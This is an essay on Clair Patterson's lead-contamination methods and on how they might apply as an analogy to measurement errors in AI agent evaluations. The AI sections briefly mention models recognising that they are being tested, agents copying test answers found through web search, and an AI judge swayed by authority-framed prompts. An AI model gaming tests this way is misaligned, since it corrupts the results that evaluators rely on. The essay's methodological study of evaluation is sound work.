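# Clair Patterson's lead measurements as a precedent for checking AI evaluations for instrument contamination

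## Instrument contamination in chemistry and in AI evaluation

Instrument contamination occurs when a measuring process adds or alters signal and the person measuring reports that signal as a property of the thing measured. The process includes everything from collecting the sample to recording the result. Small signals are the most vulnerable. A chemist who reports a billionth of a gram of lead in a piece of meat, or a tester who reports that an AI system behaved badly in 2 percent of trials, needs to know whether the procedure produced the signal.

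Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology famous for dating the Earth, studied lead contamination from the 1950s to the 1980s. He showed that many published lead measurements mostly recorded lead from hands, air, acids and containers, and he built procedures to measure and reduce this added lead. Patterson and his colleague Dorothy Settle wrote in the National Bureau of Standards' *Accuracy in Trace Analysis* (1976) that instruments of the day could measure tens of picograms of lead, while a modest tissue sample could pick up thousands of nanograms in the field. A nanogram is a thousand picograms, so the added lead could be more than ten thousand times the smallest measurable amount.

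People who test AI systems face a problem that looks similar, because the code and scenarios they build can create the results they report. It is an open question whether Patterson's approach would help them, and discussing it properly requires some terms from analytical chemistry.

### Blank, yield, spike, detection limit and natural baseline

A *blank* is a run of the whole procedure without the sample. To find the blank for a gram of muscle, a chemist uses the same acids, beaker and hours of exposure to air, but leaves out the muscle. If the instrument then reads 0.8 nanograms of lead, that lead came from the procedure. Thomas Murphy, writing in the same National Bureau of Standards volume, traced the blank to the laboratory environment, the reagents, the apparatus and the analyst. Only the reagents contribute a fairly constant amount. The other contributions vary from run to run, so Murphy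 considered it a common mistake to base a correction on a single blank.

*Yield* is the fraction of the real signal that survives a step. If a solvent extracts 90 percent of the lead from a solution, the yield is 90 percent, and three such steps in a row would keep 73 percent of the lead. A chemist can measure yield by adding a *spike*, a known amount of the substance being measured. If adding 10 nanograms raises the reading by 9, the procedure recovers 90 percent.

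Blanks and yields interact. Patterson and Settle gave a worked example in which a tissue sample holds exactly 1.00 nanogram of lead. The first steps add 0.8 nanograms of contamination. Three times after that, 90 percent of the lead passes on to the next stage and a little more contamination joins it:

(((1.00 + 0.8) × 0.9 + 0.3) × 0.9 + 0.3) × 0.9 + 0.01 ≈ 1.84

The paper prints a total of 1.87 nanograms, of which only about 0.73 came from the tissue. If the analyst subtracts all the contamination, 1.41 nanograms, from that reading, Patterson and Settle's figures give 0.46 nanograms, less than half the true amount. The subtraction removes contamination that was lost before it reached the instrument, and it doesn't restore the sample lead that was lost with it. A careless correction can therefore produce an error in the opposite direction from the contamination. To get back to 1.00, the analyst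 has to work backwards through the steps, subtracting each step's contamination and dividing by its yield.

The *detection limit* is the smallest true signal that an analyst can reliably tell apart from the variation of the blank. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities*, wrote the underlying model for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry as

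signal = blank + sensitivity × amount + random error

Large blanks are a problem mainly because they tend to vary a good deal, so the analyst cannot subtract them accurately. Murphy concluded that the only practical way to get a steadier blank is to get a smaller one.

Suppose the blank averages 10 nanograms with a standard deviation of 5. Under Currie's default convention, the analyst subtracts the average blank and declares lead present if the result exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 8 nanograms. This limits false alarms to 5 percent of lead-free samples. But a sample that contains 8 nanograms would fall below that threshold half the time. The detection limit is the amount the analyst would detect 95 percent of the time, which is 3.29 standard deviations, or about 16 nanograms. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors and a well-known average blank. If the analyst runs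 only one blank for each sample, the limit rises to about 23 nanograms.

A *natural baseline* is the level that would exist without the outside influence under study, as opposed to the level typical today. To judge whether people who handle uranium at work have too much of it in their urine, investigators need to know the level in people who do not handle it. Fassett (1995), in *Isotopic and Nuclear Analytical Techniques in Biological Systems*, noted that the "normal" figure for uranium in urine had fallen by several orders of magnitude, most likely because the methods had improved and not because people had changed. Anyone who compared a worker's level with the older, higher figure could have missed a large exposure.

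### Isotope dilution

Patterson's laboratory measured lead by isotope dilution, which is still the most accurate method. Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in mass. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, but a mass spectrometer can separate them. The chemist adds a known amount of one isotope, called the spike, to the sample and measures how far the ratio between isotopes has shifted. *Concentration determination by isotope dilution* (Dudás, 2011), a course exercise, treats the method as a mixing problem in which the atoms in the sample plus the atoms in the spike equal the atoms in the mixture.

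In ordinary lead, about 25 of every 100 atoms are lead-206 and about 50 are lead-208.

1. The chemist dissolves a sample holding an unknown amount of lead, N, adds 100 units of pure lead-206, and lets the two mix completely.
2. The mixture now holds 0.25N + 100 units of lead-206 and 0.5N units of lead-208.
3. The mass spectrometer gives the ratio of the first to the second. Suppose it is 1.5.
4. Solving (0.25N + 100) / 0.5N = 1.5 gives N = 200.

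Once the spike has mixed completely with the sample, losses don't affect the result, which Fassett counts as the method's main advantage. If the chemist spills nine-tenths of the mixture, the amounts of both isotopes fall by the same factor and the ratio is still 1.5. But if some of the sample's lead stays in an undissolved grain, the ratio reflects only the lead that dissolved, and the answer comes out too low.

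Contamination, however, changes the result. Suppose the acid and the beaker add another 200 units of ordinary lead. The mixture then holds 200 units of lead-206 and 200 of lead-208, the ratio is 1.0, and the same equation gives N = 400. The vessel does contain 400 units of ordinary lead, but only half came from the sample. Because ordinary lead has the same ratio whatever its source, the spectrometer cannot separate the two halves, and a better one would only give 400 more precisely. Contamination has a larger effect if it arrives after some of the mixture has been lost. If half the mixture is gone when 10 units of ordinary lead fall in, the result rises by 20.

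Murphy described a comparison between laboratories that shows the practical effect, though they used atomic absorption, which measures how much light the lead atoms absorb. When the laboratories analysed lead in a simple water solution that needed no chemical preparation, their results scattered around the right value. The same laboratories then analysed pig's blood, which contained about a fifth as much lead and needed some preparation. Their results were 30 to 450 percent too high, and Murphy thought uncontrolled blanks were in all probability the cause.

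Modern laboratories still have to account for the blank, and they can overcorrect for it. Pramann and Rienitz (2026), in *Blank correction in IDMS*, take a reference material with a known lead content through the same steps as the sample, so the same contamination enters both and cancels when they compare the two. They then simulate an analyst who, out of habit, also subtracts a separately measured blank. For lead, the result was between 0.57 and 14 percent too low, depending on the size of the blank.

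### The parts of an AI evaluation

In *Quality of Analytical Results*, Currie (1982) treated a chemical measurement as a chain of sampling, preparation, measurement, calculation and reporting, with room for error at every step. An AI agent's evaluation, such as a test in which it has to fix a bug in a computer program, can be laid out in the same way. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or editing files, usually over many steps.

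The *model* is the trained network, and published results are normally about it. A model only produces text, so it runs inside a *harness*, which some papers call a scaffold. This is the code that supplies prompts and tools, handles errors and determines when the run ends. A harness can lower a model's score by stopping it one step before it finishes, or by failing to parse a correct command that contains an unexpected space. It can also raise the score if its prompt contains a hint or if it retries failed attempts without reporting them.

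The *environment* is the setting in which the agent acts, including the files, the installed software, and in some tests a fictional company and its staff. A missing software package makes a task impossible for any model, and a leftover file containing the repaired program makes it trivial. In safety tests, the scenario may push the model towards the behaviour under study. A contrived scenario may also lead to *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts differently.

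A *grader* then turns the output into a score. The grader may be a program, another model or a person, and its typical fault is mislabelling. It may pass a wrong repair because its checks are too weak, or fail a correct one that does not match the expected form. The evaluation usually also produces a *log*, which stores the agent's *trajectory*, the record of what it did during the test. Logs are not raw evidence, because the evaluation software produces them too. If the harness crashes and the log shows only an empty answer, a reader may mistake a software fault for a failure of the model.

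Finally, a *leaderboard* is a public table that ranks models by score. It can attribute a score to a model alone when the score also depends on the particular harness, and it can omit unsuccessful runs. A similar omission has occurred in chemistry. Currie described an international comparison in which laboratories submitted fifteen results for radioactive material in seawater, where the true level was essentially zero. Some laboratories reported "not detected" or an upper limit, which hid any negative estimates. Only eight results were left to average, and the average was bound to be too high.

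Such faults can be hard to see because each part looks reasonable on its own. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, treat an agent benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as four coupled pieces: the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the evaluation script. They used language models to check the pieces against one another. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, the instruction specified molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text, but the evaluation script searched the answer for drug names. An agent that followed the instruction would fail. ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis problems, which its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed in several rounds. Tu and colleagues found twelve defects in the benchmark, and its creators confirmed all of them.

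Additions and losses can also offset each other. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks. The harness spoils a fifth of its correct solutions, leaving 40, and the grader wrongly passes one in six of the other 60, adding 10. The score is 50, which is correct only because the errors cancel. If a stronger model can solve 80 tasks, the same pipeline keeps 64 of its correct solutions and adds 6 false passes, for a score of 70. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 20, so using the same procedure for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

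### Test-set leakage is a different problem

In machine learning, "contamination" traditionally refers to evaluation data leaking into a model's training data, as Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. A clearer name for this is *test-set leakage*, since the model has been trained on test questions or answers.

A blood test can show high lead because the patient absorbed it working in a smelter, or because a dirty needle added it to the sample. Leakage resembles the first case. A model that has memorised the answers does produce them, and a sound grader correctly marks them as right. The mistake is to read the score as evidence that the model can work out new problems. Instrument contamination resembles the second case, because the procedure itself changes the result. Fresh, secret questions guard against leakage, but they don't fix a faulty grader,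 and fixing the grader doesn't undo memorisation.

Han and colleagues studied a case that falls between the two. Some agents search the web during a test and sometimes find a page with the test question and its answer, which they can copy. The answer then comes from the environment during the measurement. This is instrument contamination if the score is supposed to measure reasoning, but arguably just success if the tester only wants to know whether the agent can find an answer online. Whether something counts as contamination depends on what the tester claims to be measuring, and the same is true of lead. A chemist studying what people eat would want to include the lead that a food factory adds to fish, but a chemist studying the living fish would not.

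### How far the comparison might hold

No published work appears to compare Patterson's procedures with AI evaluation. The closest is *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes testing an AI system that judges scientific work by giving it a known sample and keeping a verified control. In a small organic-chemistry demonstration, the AI judge missed two deviations at first but caught them when asked to recheck in wording that invoked authority. It also raised speculative concerns about the verified reference, roughly what a chemist would call a dirty blank. The demonstration was a single run, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for any particular error rate.

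Parts of the analogy between lead chemistry and AI testing are open to doubt. Isotope dilution works because the spike behaves like the sample in every step that matters but can still be measured separately at the end. It is unclear what could play that role for a model's abilities, and an error that a tester plants may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Lead from different sources also adds together, so a chemist who knows the yields can subtract the lead that the procedure added. But a model's results depend on its prompt, tools and surroundings, and there may be no fixed share that belongs to the model alone.

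## Dating the Earth and building the clean laboratory

In 1948, as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, Patterson started measuring lead to date meteorites and, through them, the Earth. His supervisor, the chemist Harrison Brown, reasoned that iron meteorites contain almost no uranium. Uranium decays into lead, so the lead in an iron meteorite should still have the mix of isotopes it had when the solar system formed. Patterson could use that mix to work out how long uranium had been adding lead to the Earth. Brown told him the project would be "duck soup", meaning easy, as Patterson recalled in *Clair C. Patterson* (1995), an oral-history interview, but it took about five years.

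### Too much lead in the zircons

George Tilton, a fellow student who measured uranium while Patterson measured lead, described the laboratory in *Clair Cameron Patterson* (1998), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. It was in one of the oldest buildings on campus and was very dusty, and filtered-air benches and Teflon containers were not yet available. Patterson still got his blank, the lead added by the procedure itself, down to about 0.1 micrograms (100 nanograms), which Tilton considered very impressive for the time. But *The Isotopic Compositions and Concentrations of Lead in Some Chondritic Stone Meteorites* gives about 90 nanograms per gram for the Forest City meteorite, so the procedure added roughly as much lead as a gram of the stone contained.

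The two students first worked on zircon, a mineral that occurs as tiny crystals in granite. Zircon takes in uranium but almost no lead when it forms, so nearly all the lead in an old crystal comes from decay. Brown had found them a granite that formed at the same time as some uranium ores of known age. They could use that age and Tilton's uranium measurements to calculate how much lead the zircons should contain, but Patterson kept finding more.

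Patterson needed only a year or so to adapt the method to samples a thousand times smaller. Tracing the extra lead took much longer, because there was lead in everything he used, and in hair and clothing. Testing a suspected source was harder than analysing the zircon, since the test picked up lead too, so he used simultaneous equations. If a run with 10 millilitres of acid gives 30 nanograms of lead and a run with 20 millilitres gives 40, the acid contributes 1 nanogram per millilitre and everything else contributes 20 nanograms in total. The chemist can then vary something else.

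### How nuclear physics exposed bad blanks

In *The Reduction of Orders of Magnitude Errors in Lead Analyses* (1976), Patterson and Settle explained why geochemists who dated rocks had learned to control lead contamination when other analysts had not. Errors in the geochemists' blanks were "immediately exposed" because the results tended to violate the laws of nuclear physics or conflict with known geological ages.

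A zircon can be dated in two ways because uranium has two long-lived isotopes. Uranium-238 decays into lead-206 with a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, and uranium-235 decays into lead-207 with a half-life of about 0.7 billion years. Each pair gives an age, and in an undisturbed crystal the two ages must agree. A zircon exactly one billion years old that has accumulated 100 units of lead-206 will also have accumulated about 7 units of lead-207. Ordinary lead contains the two isotopes in nearly equal amounts, so contamination that adds 10 units of lead-206 also adds about 8 of lead-207. The first pair then gives an age of 1.09 billion years and the second gives 1.54 billion. This disagreement shows that something has gone wrong even if the zircon's real history is unknown, and it will still appear if the measurement is repeated with the same dirty acid.

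A mismatch between measured and predicted lead shows that there is a problem but not where the lead came in, so Patterson knew at once that his numbers were wrong but spent years finding out why. The check also requires a theory that predicts the correct amount. Physicists can calculate how much lead a billion-year-old zircon should contain, but not how much should be in a fish or a lake.

### The lead-lead age

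Patterson received his doctorate in 1951 for work on the granite, and followed Brown to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1952. There he built a much cleaner laboratory. In 1953 he extracted lead from troilite, an iron sulphide mineral, in the Canyon Diablo meteorite from Arizona. He measured the lead's isotopes on a mass spectrometer that the Chicago physicist Mark Inghram had built, and obtained an age for the Earth of about 4.5 billion years. The commonly quoted figure had been 3.3 billion, which Tilton says rested on tenuous modelling of how the lead in ore deposits had evolved. Physics Today's *Getting older*, a contemporary news report, noted that the new result agreed better with astronomers' estimates of about four billion.

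The 1953 calculation inferred the Earth's age from the troilite. To date meteorites directly, Patterson added stone meteorites, which do contain uranium. His method uses lead-204, an isotope that radioactive decay does not produce, as a fixed reference. Let *x* be the ratio of lead-206 to lead-204 in a meteorite, *y* the ratio of lead-207 to lead-204, and *T* the age. Then

x today = x at the start + (uranium-238 / lead-204) × (e^(λ₂₃₈T) − 1)

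y today = y at the start + (uranium-235 / lead-204) × (e^(λ₂₃₅T) − 1)

where the uranium amounts are today's and each λ is a decay constant, the fraction of the isotope that decays per unit of time. If two meteorites, *a* and *b*, started with the same lead at the same time, subtracting one from the other removes the starting values. Dividing the second difference by the first then removes the amounts of uranium and leaves only the ratio of uranium-238 to uranium-235, which is about 137.88 today:

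(y_a − y_b) / (x_a − x_b) = (1 / 137.88) × (e^(λ₂₃₅T) − 1) / (e^(λ₂₃₈T) − 1)

The left-hand side is the slope of a line on a graph of *y* against *x*. Meteorites of the same age should all fall on that line, whatever their uranium content, and its slope gives the age. With current decay constants of 0.98485 and 0.155125 per billion years, an age of 4.55 billion years works out as follows:

1. e^(0.98485 × 4.55) − 1 ≈ 87.33
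2. e^(0.155125 × 4.55) − 1 ≈ 1.0255
3. 87.33 / (137.88 × 1.0255) ≈ 0.618

A published result gives a check on this arithmetic. *Isotopic lead investigations on the Allende carbonaceous chondrite* found a slope of 0.6240 and an age of 4.565 billion years for that meteorite, and the formula gives the same age from that slope. Near this age, a slope 1 percent too steep adds only about 15 million years.

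Patterson (1956), in *Age of meteorites and the earth*, published ratios for five meteorites and compared them with lead from recent ocean sediment.

| Sample | Lead-206 / lead-204 | Lead-207 / lead-204 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuevo Laredo (stone) | 50.28 | 34.86 |
| Modoc (stone) | 19.48 | 15.76 |
| Forest City (stone) | 19.27 | 15.95 |
| Henbury (iron) | 9.55 | 10.38 |
| Canyon Diablo (iron) | 9.46 | 10.34 |
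| Ocean sediment | 19.0 | 15.5 |

The meteorites' lead ratios fell on one line within measurement error, and the line's slope gave an age of 4.55 ± 0.07 billion years. The troilite could serve as the starting point because it contained so little uranium. Uranium decay could have changed its lead-206 ratio by only about 0.025 out of 9.46, well below the measurement error of about 1 percent.

### Could contamination have produced the age?

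The table also shows why someone might have doubted the result. Lead from Modoc and Forest City looks much like lead from the modern ocean floor, so perhaps Patterson had measured terrestrial lead that had contaminated the stones. The straight line doesn't rule this out, because any mixture of two kinds of lead falls on a straight line between them. Meteorites containing only Canyon Diablo lead and modern terrestrial lead would line up just as well.

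The Nuevo Laredo meteorite addressed this concern. Leon Silver, a geologist at Caltech, had recommended it because it looked fresh and had a more evolved composition. Its ratio was 50, which no mixture of lead at 9 and ocean-sediment lead at 19 can reach. Tilton wrote that nobody had ever found such ratios in terrestrial rocks. Nuevo Laredo still gave the same age, which in his view removed any suspicion of major errors.

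The argument shows that contamination did not create the age, but it doesn't show that the samples were clean, and later measurements suggest that they weren't. Tatsumoto, Knight and Allegre (1973), in *Time differences in the formation of meteorites*, reported a ratio of lead-206 to lead-204 of about 200 for Nuevo Laredo, four times Patterson's value. If added terrestrial lead accounts for the whole difference, it supplied about four-fifths of the lead-204 in his sample, though a smaller share of the total lead. Pieces of one meteorite can differ, so this is an inference and not a measurement of his blank. The results for Forest City also suggest contamination. Patterson's value was about the same as modern terrestrial lead, but the later study of chondrites (the common type of stone meteorite) found that Forest City's lead was substantially less enriched by radioactive decay than average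 lead in the Earth's crust.

Contamination had little effect on the age because terrestrial lead falls close to the meteorite line, so adding it mostly moves a sample along the line and hardly changes the slope. Adding enough ocean-sediment lead to Patterson's Nuevo Laredo figures to double the lead-204 lowers the age calculated from Nuevo Laredo and Canyon Diablo by only about 0.03 billion years, which is less than his stated error. The same addition would ruin a measurement of how much lead the meteorite contains. The age is therefore weaker evidence that Patterson's laboratory was clean than it might seem. The zircons were a harder test because the amount of lead in them mattered.

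Some of this contamination may have happened before the meteorites reached any laboratory, so laboratory blanks would not include it. Unruh (1982), in *The UThPb age of equilibrated L chondrites*, corrected chondrite data for terrestrial lead acquired before analysis. Two different methods of correction gave ages of 4.551 and 4.550 billion years.

### How independent were the other checks?

Patterson wrote that three independent methods gave meteorites the same age, but this seems to overstate how well the methods confirmed each other. Potassium-argon dating depended on how often potassium-40 decays into argon, which nobody knew accurately. Depending on the value chosen, the Forest City meteorite was 4.1 or 4.7 billion years old, and a value in between made its age match the lead age. Rubidium-strontium dating depended on the half-life of rubidium, which was also in question, so Patterson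 calculated it from the lead age. His answer, 51 billion years, agreed well with the 50 billion obtained from minerals on Earth, but those minerals had also been dated by uranium-lead. These comparisons could have revealed a large error, for instance if the true age were 3.3 billion years, but not a small one.

Patterson's result contained two small errors of similar size, because his lead ratios made the meteorites look too young and his decay constants made them look too old. HyperPhysics' *Pb-Pb Isochron Dating* gives 4.48 billion years for his data with revised decay constants. Tatsumoto and colleagues used better lead ratios and newer constants to date three meteorites to between 4.53 and 4.56 billion years. With Patterson's constants, their ratios would have given 4.59 to 4.62 billion years.

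To apply the meteorite age to the Earth, Patterson argued that if terrestrial lead fitted the meteorite line, the Earth belonged to the same family and had the same age. Other researchers had used ores of different ages to estimate the Earth's ratio of uranium-238 to lead-204 at about 10. With that value, his formulas predict lead ratios of about 19.6 and 16.4, against 19.0 and 15.5 in the sediment, which he considered unexpectedly good agreement. He conceded that the Earth could be younger if it had gathered later from meteoritic material without any chemical separation, but thought this less probable. *The Age of the Earth* puts the lead age of the Earth about 0.1 billion years below that of primitive meteorites, and interprets that age as the average time at which the core separated.

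Patterson remembered able critics in America and Europe "trying to destroy my number", because proving him right would not have counted as a discovery. It took them years to control lead well enough to repeat the work.

The best ages for the oldest solids in the solar system now have errors well under a million years, and at that precision even a clean procedure can alter the signal. *Fractionation of radiogenic Pb isotopes in meteorites and their components* (2024) compared the lead that acid dissolved from meteorite samples with the lead left behind. In one meteorite, the difference was equivalent to 1 to 2 million years of age, and terrestrial contamination could not explain it. The mineral pyroxene from another meteorite showed no clear difference after similar treatment. An ordinary blank cannot detect this problem because it contains no meteorite lead for the acid to divide unevenly.

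### The laboratory by 1976

Patterson said his discoveries forced him to build a clean laboratory, since nobody else had one to copy. By 1976 he and Settle could describe a mature design. They compared an ordinary laboratory to a wind tunnel through which millions of nanograms of lead pass every day. Half a litre of ordinary laboratory air can hold a nanogram of lead, and shaking that air with a liquid in a closed bottle transfers the lead to the liquid.

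Their main defence was air pressure. Air leaks from high pressure to low, so they gave the cleanest work the highest pressure:

1. the balance room, where analysts weighed samples and measured out spikes
2. the chemical separations room
3. the instrument room
4. the area for distilling liquids and cleaning containers in acid
5. the change room
6. the corridor and the rest of the building

The instrument room had to be upstream of the acid baths, even though its equipment contained grams of contaminating metals, because acid fumes would have corroded that equipment and spread the dust. Permanently installed gauges monitored the pressure differences. Before switching off the air supply, staff had to shut down the fume hoods, which would otherwise pull dirty air into the rooms.

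Incoming air passed through four filters. A coarse one caught street dust and insects, and a medium one caught most of the remaining dust. Activated charcoal then removed gases that a dust filter would miss, including the lead compounds used in petrol. Finally, a fine paper filter caught traces of the charcoal and particles down to a few hundredths of a micrometre.

People were another source of contamination, because the hair, skin and clothing lint that made up much of the debris on the laboratory floor carried metals. Everyone washed their hands, changed into shoes, a coat and a surgical-style cap that were never for use outside the laboratory, and wore talc-free plastic gloves for nearly everything. They did not change all their clothes because Patterson and Settle found that inconvenient. At least once a week, staff flooded the floors with distilled water and repeated the rinse. Patterson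 and Settle also recommended a rough chemical analysis of each paint and construction material before using it.

### Cleaning the bottles and reagents

Cleaning a Teflon sample bottle took more than nine days. After removing grease and surface salts, the chemist filled the bottle with concentrated nitric acid and left it in a bath of the same acid at 70 °C for three days. The chemist then heated it with very dilute, very pure acid for one day, and with a fresh batch for five more. The bottle stayed in a plastic bag, full of dilute acid, until someone needed it.

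Patterson and Settle based this routine on measurements of the lead released by the bottle walls. During the first four or five days in hot dilute acid, a two-litre bottle released 20 to 40 nanograms of lead. The release then settled at 1 nanogram a day for polyethylene and 2.5 for Teflon, and at room temperature it was about a tenth of that. Aqua regia, a harsher mixture of concentrated acids, caused a larger initial release but left the bottle no cleaner. They also reported, but couldn't explain, that cold concentrated acid seemed to draw out less lead than their dilute-acid measurements implied.

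Purifying the reagents took as much work. Commercial chloroform contained about 50 nanograms of lead per millilitre. Distilling it three times reduced this to 0.012, and washing it with acid before the distillations reduced it to 0.002, a 25,000-fold reduction. The resin for separating metals soaked in acid for three months, with a change of acid each month. Patterson and Settle bought their acids from the National Bureau of Standards but still tested every bottle and recommended returning any with more than 0.04 nanograms of lead per millilitre.

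### A separate blank for each source

Patterson and Settle insisted that an analyst must know how much lead each reagent, the air and the container walls contribute. With a single blank for the whole procedure, they could have measured the total lead they were adding, but they would not have known which part of the work to improve. The yield correction also depends on the separate figures for each source.

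| Source | Lead contributed |
|---|---|
| Air in the evaporating chamber | 0.004 ng per hour |
| Two-litre sample bottle | about 1 ng |
| Other containers and tools | 0.1 ng per analysis (assumed) |
| Purified water | less than 0.1 ng per kg |
| Concentrated acids | about 0.01 ng per ml |
| Purified chloroform | about 0.002 ng per ml |
| Separation resin | about 0.1 ng per ml |
| Filter, 47 mm wide | less than 1 ng |

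To measure how much lead the bottle contributed, Patterson and Settle filled a clean one with their purest water, added a little acid and a lead spike, and heated it for a day at 55 °C. They then extracted and analysed the lead, subtracted the amounts they expected from the water, the acid and the extraction, and assigned the rest to the bottle. This method only works if the other blanks are already known, so an error in the acid's blank would cause an error in the bottle's. Their figure for other containers had weaker support because they assumed it, although tracer experiments suggested that the true value was no higher.

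An analyst who knows how much lead each source adds can predict the blank for a new procedure. Dissolving a piece of tuna took 6 millilitres of nitric acid (0.072 nanograms of lead), 2 millilitres of perchloric acid (0.036), a dish (0.05) and seven hours of exposure to air (0.028), for a total of 0.19 nanograms. Doubling the evaporation time would add only 0.028 nanograms, compared with 0.072 for doubling the nitric acid. All the steps of the tuna analysis together added about 1.4 nanograms, roughly a seventieth of Patterson's blank in Chicago, though the procedures were different.

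A blank can also depend on the method of measurement. Two of the reagents, ammonium citrate and potassium cyanide, held traces of ordinary lead that purification did not remove. When an analyst used isotope dilution, some of this lead exchanged with lead in the spike and altered the isotope ratio. A chemist using another method would probably have measured less than a tenth as much lead from the same reagents. Patterson and Settle reduced the effect by first treating the reagents with a small amount of a single lead isotope, which left less ordinary lead to exchange.

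Even with all these figures, they offered their instructions only as a rough guide and told readers to consult people who already worked in clean laboratories. Their list, which they called partial, had eight entries, including Tilton and Tatsumoto.

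## Lead in tuna: laboratories that measured their own contamination

Chemists can't predict how much lead a tuna should contain, as they can with a zircon, so the result can look believable even when they have contaminated the sample. Settle and Patterson (1980) argued in *Lead in Albacore* that analytical error had hidden heavy lead pollution in canned tuna for decades.

### Fresh and canned albacore

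A US government fisheries laboratory had reported about 400 nanograms of lead per gram in the fresh muscle of albacore tuna and 700 in canned muscle. Settle and Patterson, at Caltech, found 0.3 in fresh muscle and 1,400 in canned, according to Tilton. The fisheries laboratory's figures suggest that most of the lead in canned tuna was already in the fish when it was caught. Settle and Patterson's figure for canned muscle is about 4,700 times their figure for fresh, which means that nearly all of the lead arrived after the catch.

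Tilton attributes the higher figures to the "National Marine Services laboratories", probably meaning the National Marine Fisheries Service. Settle and Patterson thanked G. M. Meaburn for help in analysing tuna muscle. Meaburn co-wrote that agency's survey of metals in seafood, *National Marine Fisheries Service Survey of Trace Elements in the Fishery Resource* (Hall, Zook and Meaburn, 1978).

The two laboratories' results for canned tuna, 700 and 1,400 nanograms per gram, were fairly close. Both could be correct for different cans, since Patterson and Settle had earlier found between 100 and 900 nanograms per gram in cans from grocery stores. The fisheries laboratory's plausible result for canned tuna may have made its result for fresh tuna look more credible, although the fresh tuna result was more than a thousand times too high.

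Contamination distorts the lowest readings most. Suppose fresh muscle really holds 0.3 nanograms of lead per gram, a particular can holds 300, and the procedure adds 400 to both. The readings are then about 400 and 700, as the fisheries laboratory found. The difference is still about 300, but the ratio has fallen from a thousand to less than two. This is only an illustration, since real contamination would vary between samples.

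Subtracting an average blank would not have corrected the result for fresh tuna. If the added 400 nanograms varied with a standard deviation of only 40, the detection limit would be about 130 nanograms per gram, more than 400 times the lead concentration in the fish.

Settle and Patterson's headline figure was that lead in canned tuna exceeded natural concentrations 10,000-fold, which is larger than the factor of 4,700. An earlier paper shows how such a number can arise. Michael Burnett, a doctoral student in Patterson's laboratory, reprinted the paper in his thesis, *The Occurrence and Distribution of Ca, Sr, Ba, and Pb* (Burnett, 1980). The paper compared 0.3 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh muscle with 500 in grocery-store tuna, a factor of about 1,700. It then multiplied that factor by ten because industrial lead had probably raised the level in the upper ocean tenfold. The factor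 of 1,700 came from measurements of fresh and canned fish, but the extra factor of ten was an estimate of how much lead had reached the sea.

### The split sample

The gap between 0.3 and 400 nanograms per gram could have come from the fish, from the way each laboratory prepared the muscle, or from the analysis. To narrow this down, the fisheries laboratory analysed fresh muscle that Caltech had prepared and found 20 nanograms per gram.

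| Prepared by | Analysed by | Lead in fresh muscle (ng/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Caltech | 0.3 |
| Caltech | Fisheries laboratory | 20 |
| Fisheries laboratory | Fisheries laboratory | 400 |

When Caltech prepared the muscle, having the fisheries laboratory analyze it instead of Caltech raised the result by about 20. When the fisheries laboratory also prepared the muscle, the result rose by a further 380. If these contributions simply add together, about 95 percent of the false lead entered before the analysis began, and a perfect instrument would still have read about 380. Better preparation alone would have removed most of the error but left the result more than 60 times too high.

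This reasoning assumes that the fish were similar, but the 400 and the 20 came from different muscle, so some of the difference could be real. Caltech could have tested this by analysing muscle prepared at the fisheries laboratory. A result near 380 would have shown that the lead was in the muscle before the analysis began. Tilton mentions no such test. He also reports only one exchanged sample, and a method normally used for hundreds of nanograms may not have measured 20 very precisely. The 95 percent is therefore a rough estimate, though the analysis would have to be far more erratic to account for most of the 400.

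### Cutting clean muscle from a dirty fish

Preparation matters so much because a tuna's skin contains several thousand nanograms of lead per gram, roughly 10,000 times as much as the muscle beneath it. At 3,000 nanograms per gram, one milligram of skin contains as much lead as ten grams of muscle. The first cut can therefore ruin a sample by transferring a trace of skin to the muscle, even if the chemist does everything else in a perfectly clean room.

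Patterson and Settle therefore kept the fish frozen inside three clean plastic bags and thawed it just enough to cut. Wearing plastic gloves, one person held the fish, another cut it, and a third pulled back the skin with acid-cleaned tweezers. The cutter treated the area around the first incision as contaminated, used a fresh blade to cut the skin further back, and changed blades again before exposing a larger area. Commercial blade holders contained unsuitable metals, so the cutter held the blades directly.

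They cut a slab of muscle from well inside the exposed area and laid it on a chilled plastic block. Then they shaved all six sides and threw the shavings away, turning the slab so that each new surface touched only an unused part of the block. They had to plan the whole operation in advance to finish before the muscle thawed.

Burnett tested part of this routine on mussels. He prepared two samples of muscle in the clean laboratory but shaved only one. The unshaved sample contained 56 nanograms of lead per gram and the shaved one 25. Filtered air and pure acids had not prevented contamination from the animal's own surface.

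### Barium as a control element

Settle and Patterson also measured barium in the albacore. It varied by only about a factor of two across the samples, while lead varied by a factor of thousands. Barium is a useful comparison because an animal's body handles it much as it handles lead, and both metals tend to follow calcium into the bones. Patterson and Settle found in *Comparative Distributions of Alkalies, Alkaline Earths and Lead among Major Tissues* that a tuna's skeleton holds about 70 percent of its barium and 70 percent of its lead.

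If drying or stray bone fragments had caused the higher lead in the canned muscle, the barium should have risen too. Solder adds lead but little barium. The barium stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the extra lead came from outside the fish.

Patterson explained the underlying idea in his oral-history interview. In his example, an animal's gut holds 100 units of calcium and one of barium. About 90 units of the calcium pass into the blood, but only 5 percent of the barium does, so the ratio of barium to calcium falls about eighteenfold. Similar steps occur along the food chain. Patterson found that the ratio of barium to calcium was about 100 times lower in people than in rocks, but the ratio of lead to calcium was about the same. He concluded that people contained about 100 times too much lead. Later measurements put the factor at about 1,000, so the comparison with barium had correctly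 shown an excess of lead but underestimated it about tenfold.

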